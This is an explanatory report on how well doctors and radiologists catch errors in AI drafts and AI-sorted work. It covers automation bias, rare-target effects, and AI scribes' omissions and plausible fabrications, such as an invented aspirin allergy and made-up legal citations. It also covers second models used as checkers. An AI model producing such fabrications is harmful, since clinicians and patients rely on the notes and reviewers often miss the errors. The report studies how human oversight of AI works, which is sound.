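Huang and colleagues checked quality partly by counting addenda, which are notes that radiologists add to finished reports, in this case to correct errors. Radiologists added them to 17 of the 11,980 reports that started from AI drafts and 16 of the 11,980 earlier reports. The researchers take this to suggest that quality did not change, but with so few addenda, chance could hide a large difference. The figures are compatible with anything from about half as many correctable errors with AI to about twice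 as many.

Addenda also reflect only the errors that someone later noticed and chose to correct. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* puts the everyday error rate in radiology at 3% to 5%. At that rate, 11,980 reports would contain about 360 to 600 errors, and 17 addenda would cover at most one in twenty of them. Many of the rest would be trivial, but some would be missed findings still undiscovered.

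Reading scans a second time reveals more errors. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 CT and MRI scans that residents had reported overnight. They disagreed with something in 14.5% of the reports, and in 5.6% the disagreement would have changed the patient's treatment. Residents make more errors than consultants, so these rates do not apply to all radiologists.

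Huang and colleagues asked other radiologists to rate 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from an AI draft, and the raters found no difference in accuracy. This check is stronger than counting addenda, but it can't rule out a rise in rare, serious misses. If 1% of reports missed something critical, the 400 reports in each group would contain about four such misses, and a rise to 1.5% would add two. Researchers would need about 7,700 independently checked reports in each group to detect that rise reliably. Acosta and colleagues had 30 AI-assisted reports, which is far too few.

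*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger evaluation, on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. It reports that radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when they used First Read, a drafting tool from the company Aidoc. This is good evidence that AI drafts do not make finished reports worse overall.

AI drafts can reduce the total number of errors even if radiologists catch few of the AI's mistakes. Suppose the drafts point out 30 abnormalities that a radiologist would have missed, but also lead the radiologist to accept 10 mistakes they would not have made alone. The finished reports then contain 20 fewer errors. Experiments that give radiologists incorrect AI prompts on mammograms test separately whether the AI's mistakes lead radiologists into error.

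### Speed and volume without AI

The most direct evidence on speed is a small experiment from 2015, before AI drafts existed. Five radiologists each reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They had major misses in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse when they hurried. If we treat the scans as independent, the increase is plausibly between about 3 and 30 percentage points.

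Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a critique by Muroff and Berlin, who object to generalising from studies like this one, with few radiologists and few scans. The effect of speed probably also depends on the type of scan. According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists may be able to read simple X-rays quickly with little loss of accuracy, but speed commonly harms the reading of complex scans such as CT. The experiment also forced the radiologists to do every part of their work faster, whereas a radiologist whose AI draft has removed half the dictation can finish sooner without examining the images any faster.

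Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (Medical Xpress, 2023) describes a comparison of brain and spine scans with and without errors, matched by radiologist and type of scan. Errors were more common on busy shifts and when the radiologist took longer. Difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong, so a slow reading can indicate a hard case.

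*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million scans from a company whose radiologists read remotely. Its quality records contained 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15% of scans. Shifts with at least one of these averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts. This looks like strong evidence that busy shifts produce worse readings, but a longer list of scans also offers more chances for an error. If every scan carried the same small risk, the average size of a shift with an error would be roughly:

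Average shift size + (standard deviation² ÷ average shift size) = 67.6 + (60.2² ÷ 67.6) ≈ 121 scans

The actual figure of 119 is almost the same, so this comparison gives no evidence that the risk per scan rises with volume. The study's finding that errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift may be better evidence of fatigue, though that depends on how many scans the radiologists read in those hours.

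Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided this problem by dividing the number of errors by the number of scans. They used records of 643 errors in more than 250,000 brain and spine scans at a US academic hospital. Radiologists made 1.34 recorded errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. The rate was lower on shifts of more than 90 scans, but there were few of those. The researchers propose a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift.

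The researchers chose the cutoffs that best separated the error rates, which tends to exaggerate the differences. Shifts ranged from 6 to 12 hours, so some high-volume shifts may have been long rather than hurried. But the researchers suspect that busy shifts had a higher share of simple scans, which would make the effect of volume larger than it appears.

More recent evidence is less clear. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a 2025 study of emergency reports, found a lower correction rate at night, when radiologists handled 20 reports an hour, than during the day, when they handled 26. The difference in correction rates could be due to chance.

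A volume target can lower accuracy by leaving less time for each scan or by adding scans to the shift. AI drafts can make up for the lost time but not for the added scans. At the average times that Huang and colleagues measured, a radiologist with six hours for reporting could complete 114 X-rays without drafts and 135 with them. If the drafts save only dictation time, the radiologist can look at each X-ray for as long as before, but has 21 more to examine and less dictation to break up the viewing. Errors per X-ray might then rise even if the radiologist doesn't hurry. None of these studies measured how many findings radiologists missed when they were given AI drafts and a higher target.

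## What happens to human detection when AI sorts or labels the work first?

AI can change what people detect even when they have as much time as before. In pre-filtering, software determines which items a person sees, in what order, or with what label. In experiments, readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare or when the software fails to mark one. In large screening trials, readers still find at least as many cancers with AI as without it, because the extra cancers it helps them find make up for those it causes them to miss.

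Three effects are easy to confuse. The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets are, the vigilance decrement on how long someone has been watching, and automation bias on what the software has displayed. All three could affect a radiologist near the end of a long list of films that AI has labelled normal. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a rest break might restore attention but would not make cancers more common or an AI label less persuasive.

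### Rare targets and the decision threshold

Psychologists analyse detection with signal detection theory, which separates a reader's ability from their willingness to raise an alarm. Suppose every film gives the reader some level of suspicion. Films with a cancer look more suspicious on average, but some normal films look worse than some cancers. The reader marks a film as abnormal when the suspicion passes a threshold. Two formulas describe this:

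d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is sensitivity in the medical sense, the false alarm rate is one minus specificity, and z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The sensitivity index, d′, measures how well the reader tells the two kinds of film apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold, and a higher value means the reader requires stronger evidence. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, warns that psychologists usually mean d′ by "sensitivity", while doctors mean the hit rate. Sensitivity in the medical sense can therefore fall while d′ stays the same.

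The reader in the earlier chest X-ray example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, has a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.40. If c rises to 0.90 and d′ doesn't change, the reader finds 63% of cancers instead of 80%, and wrongly marks 1.6% of clear films instead of 5%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 films.

| | c = 0.40 | c = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 films show a cancer | 100 missed, 25 false alarms | 183 missed, 8 false alarms |
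| 20 films show a cancer | 4 missed, 49 false alarms | 7 missed, 16 false alarms |

The higher threshold raises total errors from 125 to 191 when half the films show a cancer, but cuts them from 53 to 23 when only 2% do, because nearly all the possible errors are then false alarms. Someone trying to make the fewest errors should therefore demand more evidence as what they are looking for becomes rarer. In cancer screening this habit is harmful, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

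In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

Trained experts also miss more abnormalities when they are rare. In one experiment, cytologists in Boston checking cell samples for signs of cervical cancer missed 17% of the abnormal samples when half of all samples were abnormal, and 30% when few were. A group in South Wales, who saw different samples, missed 27% and 42% respectively.

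*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the screening workload of a US hospital, slowly enough that prevalence stayed around 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary screening.

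Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. If a higher threshold were the only change, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The radiologists therefore seem to have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from normal films in the clinic, perhaps because of interruptions, though with so few cases the difference could also be due to chance.

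The wider evidence suggests that rarity mainly raises searchers' threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made searchers much more reluctant to report a target (by 1.8 standard deviations), but did not reliably change their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). Professionals did not differ detectably from novices, and strict time limits did not detectably enlarge the effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

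Searchers showed a larger shift when they were told immediately after each item whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthened their expectation of finding nothing. Professionals who check AI output rarely get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate how much the rarity of errors affects them.

Fleck and Mitroff suggest instead that searchers often see the rare target, but only after they have pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They let ten of their 20 volunteers reverse their previous answer. At 2% prevalence, these ten missed 10% of targets, while the others missed 31%. The ten had missed only 4% at 50% prevalence, but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

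The researchers put a radiologist's time at 30 to 90 seconds per X-ray, but their volunteers averaged under three seconds per image. Habitual key presses are therefore unlikely to explain most of the cancers missed in the study by Evans and colleagues. Such key presses seem more likely when a professional approves many short AI drafts in a row with the same click, and an undo button might help then.

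Other researchers dispute the cause of the low-prevalence effect or find no effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people disengage more often when targets are rare, which would make the effect partly a failure of attention. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy. If rarity doesn't make people miss easy targets, reviewers should still catch obvious AI errors however rare they become, and the extra misses should mainly be subtle errors.

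### Time on task

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection during long, monotonous watching. In Mackworth's classic experiments, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to notice when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their detection dropped after half an hour (described in Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*).

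The largest test in medicine found no such drop. In England two people read each screening mammogram, usually going through a batch in the same order, so if attention fades, both are least attentive to the same women's films. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016) therefore randomly assigned batches so that the second reader went through half of them in the opposite order.

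The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. When readers examined cases in opposite orders, they detected cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.87% when they used the same order. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The plausible range for the difference was −0.02 to 0.04 points, which rules out a gain that large.

Half of those batches contained 35 women or fewer, which might be too short for attention to fade. The 2024 analysis tracked results for about 1.07 million of the women across longer sessions, of up to 200 consecutive examinations without a break of at least 20 minutes. The share of cancers found did not change. The recall rate (the share of women the reader wanted to call back for tests) fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

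These readers became a quarter faster with no measurable drop in the cancers they detected, so shorter review time doesn't always mean worse detection. However, they set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. An enforced quota takes away some of that control, and the English data don't cover readers working under one.

The 2024 paper also describes a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries raised their threshold as they worked, but that the effect on the number of cancers found differed.

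A reader whose accuracy stays steady for two hours in the morning can still do worse late in a long shift. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a comparison of 8,062 images read by ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies affected 2% of reports in the last two hours of a shift and 1% of earlier ones. Approving AI drafts that are nearly always right might also resemble watching Mackworth's clock more than reading mammograms does, because the reviewer has less to do.

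### When the software marks the wrong thing, or nothing

Automation bias can occur without rare targets or a long shift. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten breast screening readers from England's health service, with a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms alone, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit that marked suspicious areas.

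The researchers chose the cases so that the software was often wrong. It had correctly marked the cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. Of the 20 women without cancer, it had raised a false alarm in 14 and correctly marked nothing in six.

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). Two-thirds of the 60 women had cancer, so rarity can't explain the fall, and fading attention is an unlikely cause in such a short test.

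The false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Specificity on those 14 cases rose from a very low 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers called back fewer healthy women even though the software had wrongly marked something on each of their films.

Every reader judged the mammograms without AI first, so part of both changes could come from a general reluctance to call women back in the second round. The eye-tracking results count somewhat against this explanation, because *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers changed how they looked at the images only when the software was wrong.

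On the missed cancers, readers' eyes paused on the image less often, falling from 0.47 to 0.44 times per second. On the false alarms, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, according to the researchers' abstract. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter pauses for the missed cancers instead. Both changes are small compared with a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

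The study was small, it used one company's software, and the readers had little experience with AI. By design, the software missed 35% of the cancers in the test set. Readers who use a much more reliable system every day might trust it more, which could make the fall larger in practice, or they might learn which cancers it tends to miss.

Alberdi and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with an older generation of mammography software. Of the cancers the software failed to mark, readers recognised 46% when they worked without it and 21% when they worked with it. AI drafts that leave out a finding may pose the same problem, since the reader again has nothing on the page to question.

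Wrong labels can mislead people too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

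Experience gave stronger protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans. Of the scans on which the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both with and without AI. A false mark at least gives an expert a specific place to check, and they can then decide that the software is wrong.

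Readers may also be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly when a mistaken first opinion came from AI rather than a person. The AI matched human sensitivity but raised more false alarms, so many of its mistakes were probably ones that experienced readers are good at rejecting. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%).

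### Which pile do people read?

Pre-filtering makes cancers more common among the examinations the software sends on and rarer among those it clears. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 50 of them have cancer, a prevalence of 0.5%. The software clears 7,000 examinations, two of which contain a cancer, and sends on the other 3,000. The table uses the average reading time in the English data, 69 seconds.

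| | Sent on by AI | Cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Cancers | 48 | 2 |
| Prevalence | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| Hours to read the whole pile | 58 | 134 |
| Reading hours per cancer present | 1.2 | 67 |

If people read only the examinations that the software sends on, cancers are about three times as common in their pile as before. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect, though perhaps not by much. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes Wolfe's comment that clearing half the cases would only double prevalence, from 0.4% to 0.8%. Both figures are far below the 50% at which searchers do well in experiments. No person reads the examinations in the cleared pile, which include two cancers.

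If people read the cleared pile to check the software, they face one cancer in every 3,500 examinations. Mitroff and Biggs studied such rare targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using records of a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These figures may not carry over to the cleared pile, because the players were not radiologists and they came across other illegal items more often, whereas the pile has almost no cancers of any kind.

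Reading the cleared pile can also lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women. If readers recalled 3% of the women in it, about 210 would have further tests, and the programme would find at most two cancers. A high threshold for recall may therefore be sensible. But if readers almost never recall a woman from the cleared pile, human sign-off adds little protection.

Some software changes only the order in which readers see the films. At the Singapore hospital that Sridharan and colleagues studied, AI reordered the chest X-ray queue and waiting times fell sharply. If the sorting is accurate, patients with urgent findings benefit from faster results, whether or not detection changes. Sorting also groups the suspicious films together, leaving a long run of apparently normal ones at the end. By the time readers reach an abnormality that the software missed, they might be tired and expect to find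 nothing. Sorting might instead help them find it, since Wolfe reports that a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped searchers find the rare ones that followed.

### When the AI's errors are the rare target

Of the 3,000 examinations the software sends for review, 2,952 contain no cancer, so readers regularly practise overruling it. Of the 7,000 it clears, only two contain cancer. Readers may be better at rejecting false alarms than at catching missed cancers partly because they see false alarms far more often.

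The 2005 experiment gives a rough idea of how far the catch rate might fall as a model improves. Suppose reviewers of AI drafts missed errors at the same rates as the volunteers missed tools. If half of 1,000 drafts contained an error, reviewers would catch 465 errors and miss 35. If 1% contained an error, they would catch seven and miss three. The share of errors missed would rise from 7% to 30%, but the finished work would contain far fewer errors.

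Reviewers contribute much less with the better model, and their employer will find it harder to know how well they are doing. To measure the catch rate on 100 AI errors, an auditor would need about 200 drafts from the worse model and 10,000 from the better one.

None of the experiments above varied an AI system's error rate while people checked its drafts, so the example rests on an analogy with visual search. Comparing a sentence with a medical record may work differently from looking for a tool in a picture. A better model's errors could be subtler as well as rarer, which would lower the catch rate further.

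### Why screening can improve anyway

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram, and those with low scores went to one radiologist instead of two. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% with the usual two radiologists, and AI did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

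This is much stronger evidence about patients' outcomes than a test with ten readers and 60 selected cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises another trial that favoured AI, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent human readings, and cancer detection held up, although disagreements that needed a further decision rose by 38%. A week after the July 2026 eye-tracking paper, the same journal published a study in which, according to Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

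Trials like these are compatible with a poor catch rate on the AI's own misses, because those misses are a small share of all cancers. If the software misses a share m of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as it did for Taib and colleagues, readers break even when their sensitivity on the other cancers rises by:

32 × m ÷ (1 − m) percentage points

If readers do 32 percentage points worse on the cancers the software misses, they must do better on the ones it marks to keep overall detection the same. They need a gain of 3.6 points on the marked cancers if the software misses 10% of all cancers, eight points if it misses 20%, and about 17 if it misses 35%, as in the test set. The overall gain in the Swedish trial was 6.7 points. With software that missed 10% of cancers, readers could have produced that gain by doing 11 points better on the marked cancers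 and 32 points worse on the unmarked ones.

In one eye-tracking experiment, radiologists were more accurate with AI but looked at less of the breast. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, a measure of how well they separated cancers from normal mammograms rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Total reading time barely changed. Looking mainly where the software points is efficient when it points to the right place, but it leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

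For a screening programme deciding whether to adopt AI, the total number of cancers found matters more than the share of the software's misses that readers catch. That share becomes important if the software gets worse. In an editorial on the July 2026 study, which Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to good software might overlook a change in its performance after an update. She recommended that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of local cases.

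Suppose readers find 90% of the cancers that the software marks, and an update raises the share of cancers the software leaves unmarked from 10% to 20%. Overall sensitivity falls by about two percentage points if readers find 71% of the unmarked cancers, and by about five if they find 39%.

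## Why do omissions and plausible fabrications get past reviewers?

A reviewer can check a statement in an AI draft by tracing it to its source, but to find an omission they have to read through the source, which uses up the time the draft saved. A fabrication is quick to check, but if it is plausible for the patient, nothing prompts the reviewer to check it. In the most direct experiment, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and missed visible mistakes about as often as omissions. A second AI model can catch some of these errors, but it is also poor at detecting omissions unless it starts from a list of facts to look for.

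### The time each check takes

Suppose a 20-minute visit produces a note of 30 statements. That number is realistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on consultations that averaged about 25 to 33 core facts, depending on where the consultations came from.

To check the statement "takes ramipril 5 mg daily", the doctor searches the transcript for "ramipril", reads the line and moves on. At ten seconds per statement, checking the whole note takes five minutes. A doctor in a hurry can check only the drugs, doses and allergies.

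When a note omits something, the doctor has no word to search for, so they have to go through the visit from the beginning and check that the note covers each point. Replaying the recording takes 20 minutes. The transcript would be about 3,000 words and take 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The last column of the table uses the four minutes of checking time per note from the earlier example of a doctor with a scribe.

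| Check | Time for one visit | Share done in four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trace all 30 statements | 5 minutes | 80% |
| Read the whole transcript | 12 minutes | 33% |
| Replay the recording | 20 minutes | 20% |

A draft with more omissions is also quicker to check. If the scribe leaves out ten of 30 facts, the doctor has only 20 statements to trace and finishes sooner, though the note is worse.

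Doctors who saw the patient can check the note more quickly from memory, which may be enough for anything important. Memory is less reliable at the end of a full clinic, and a reviewer who was not in the room has no memory of the visit to check against. A mental checklist of allergies, current drugs and follow-up will reveal gaps under those headings, but it won't reveal that the note omits chest pain the patient mentioned as they were leaving.

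Reviewers miss many omissions even when they are looking for them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to mark important content missing from AI summaries of visits and hospital stays, and to edit the summaries. With the source but no other help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. The study used an AI model, GPT-5, to determine what counted as an omission, so the clinicians may have thought some of the "missed" items unimportant.

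### Fabrications that fit the patient

Some errors make no sense, so a reader can spot them without looking at the source. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), which any doctor who reads the line will correct.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected errors that are much harder to spot in *One note in three*. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one note, the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Another recorded an ECG as done when the patient still had to book it. Two products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold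 an important treatment for a heart attack.

A doctor might expect to see any of these entries in that kind of note. The same medical knowledge that lets a doctor spot "plant care" at once makes the antihistamine look right. Fox and his colleagues expect such errors to be easy to miss, but they did not test whether doctors catch them.

Small deviations may also be more common than outright inventions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 59 confirmed errors in AI answers to questions about heart treatment. A numerical threshold was wrong in 42% of them, and the strength or logic of a recommendation was wrong in 24%. Only 10% attributed something to a source that did not support it.

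Invented court cases can get past reviewers because nobody looks them up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, although looking up a case in a legal database takes about a minute.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, to test whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts. They asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth suggested a stomach bug when a child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis,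 a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to correct each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. That is at most nine doctors per draft, so at least four others edited the draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors rated the drafts trustworthy and 75% rated them safe.

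The time it takes to search the source is probably not the only reason omissions get through. If it were, doctors should have caught many more of the visible mistakes than of the missing warnings. Five of the 20 caught the missed ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any of the other errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fox and colleagues therefore suggest that human reviewers, unlike AI checkers, miss both kinds of error about equally.

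The length of the source may explain this result. A patient's message takes seconds to reread, so an omission is quick to find. But the doctor has to diagnose the child from the message, not just judge whether the reply reads well, and a sensible-sounding reply about stomach viruses makes that seem unnecessary. The result may not apply to visit notes, where the source is 20 minutes long.

More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty. Errors may be rarer in practice, and the low-prevalence effect could then lower the catch rate further. On the other hand, no real patients were at risk, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many would have given outdated vaccine advice on their own.

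Evidence from real messages is more favourable. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used, and 0.69 in the 1,438 that they discarded. Clinicians therefore seem to reject many bad drafts. A few types of subtle error were more common in the drafts they used, including failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, but that difference was 1.1 percentage points, or only one or two of the 132 drafts.

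### How common the errors are

Asgari and colleagues ran the largest sentence-by-sentence study, which covered 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. Doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the fabrications were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Fox and colleagues note that Asgari's team had ties to a company that sells AI note-writing software.

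A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If errors fell at random, the share of 30-sentence notes with at least one fabrication would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

About 18% of notes would contain a serious error. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make both shares smaller. Even so, the calculation shows how a low error rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per document. Williams and colleagues, whose results Bedi and colleagues cite, found fabrications in 42% of AI summaries of emergency visits. In hospital discharge summaries that Bedi and colleagues generated with Llama 3.3, an older model, GPT-5 judged that 8.5% of sentences had no support in the record.

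*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which doctors rated 356 of their own AI drafts and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. That figure excludes any omissions the doctors didn't notice.

The audit of three scribes found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of 565 notes. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%. Two AI models judged whether each suspected error was real, and a third settled disagreements. To test how much the result depended on their standard, Fox and colleagues replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one on a sample of the notes. The share of suspected errors that the models confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of those notes counted as containing an error, depending on the standard.

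That makes it hard to say what share of errors are omissions. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers, but only 23% in this one. They may be less common when the software has a fixed set of items to record. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that recorded medication histories from video made 36 wrong entries and 10 omissions in 2,160 items.

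### Doctors' own notes have gaps too

Defenders of AI drafts can reply that doctors also forget things and make mistakes. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in a set of British consultations and 7.1 in an American set. In the British set, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all grades.

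These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 31.3% for AI notes, though they look far worse, because they come from a different standard, and a good note leaves out much of what people say in a consultation. Doctors do better in comparisons that apply the same standard to both kinds of note. In a scribe company's study of its own product, which Fox and colleagues cite, raters found fabrications in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. In a larger comparison, 30 raters judged notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people without knowing who had written them. They scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality, though the rating scale has given inconsistent results elsewhere.

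Doctors also omit facts from notes they write themselves, so not every uncaught AI omission is a new harm. But a doctor who writes the note recalls the visit and decides what to leave out. When AI drafts the note, the software makes that first selection, and the doctor may never learn what it dropped.

### Planted errors in radiology reports

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) compared radiologists with a language model, DeepSeek-R1, at finding errors that clinical experts had planted in Chinese emergency reports. Twelve radiologists, in two groups of six, proofread 100 reports containing 64 errors, and so did the model. The researchers showed the model six example reports before one of its attempts.

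With the examples, the model found 84% of all errors and all 12 omissions. According to the study's abstract, two residents found 25% and 50% of the omissions. But the detailed results list 5 of 12 (42%) for the first resident, and the 25% figure matches the model's score without examples, so it may be a copying mistake. The best senior radiologist found 11 of the 12 omissions and 94% of all errors.

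In the detailed results, the 12 radiologists together caught 62% of omissions and 63% of wrong insertions. People in the simulation with patient messages also did about equally well on both.

But the omissions in this test could often be detected from the report's text alone. In one example of an omission, the findings section described fluid in the sinuses and the conclusion called the scan normal. A reader can catch that contradiction without the images, which neither the radiologists nor the model had. The test therefore measures how well they proofread, but not whether either would notice that a report fails to mention a tumour visible on the scan.

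The researchers also ran the model on 800 real reports. It flagged 207, of which 117 had true errors, most often omissions. The other 90 were false alarms, though the researchers thought 17 of them suggested useful improvements. A radiologist using the model would have to recheck about one report in four.

### Using a second model as the checker

AI checkers do worse when an omission creates no contradiction. Fox and colleagues gave checkers a transcript and pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Eight versions of a checker ranked the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Random guessing would score 50%. Telling the checker to look for missing information raised more alarms on both faulty and complete notes.

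Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the faulty notes. The eight basic checkers ran without extra time to reason, and newer models might do better. The lead researcher's company, Composo, uses AI checkers in its own work.

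A list of facts could help human reviewers in the same way, because they would quickly look up 30 facts in a short note instead of searching through a 20-minute recording. An AI model would normally have to write the list and could also leave things out, but in one test by Fox and colleagues, a model recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down.

Bedi and colleagues highlighted source sentences that a summary had probably missed. Clinicians without the highlights found 50.4% of omissions. Clinicians with them marked 60.3%, and the highlights alone covered 56.7%. These overlapped considerably, but each included omissions missing from the other, so together they covered 79.0%. Reviews took no longer with the highlights.

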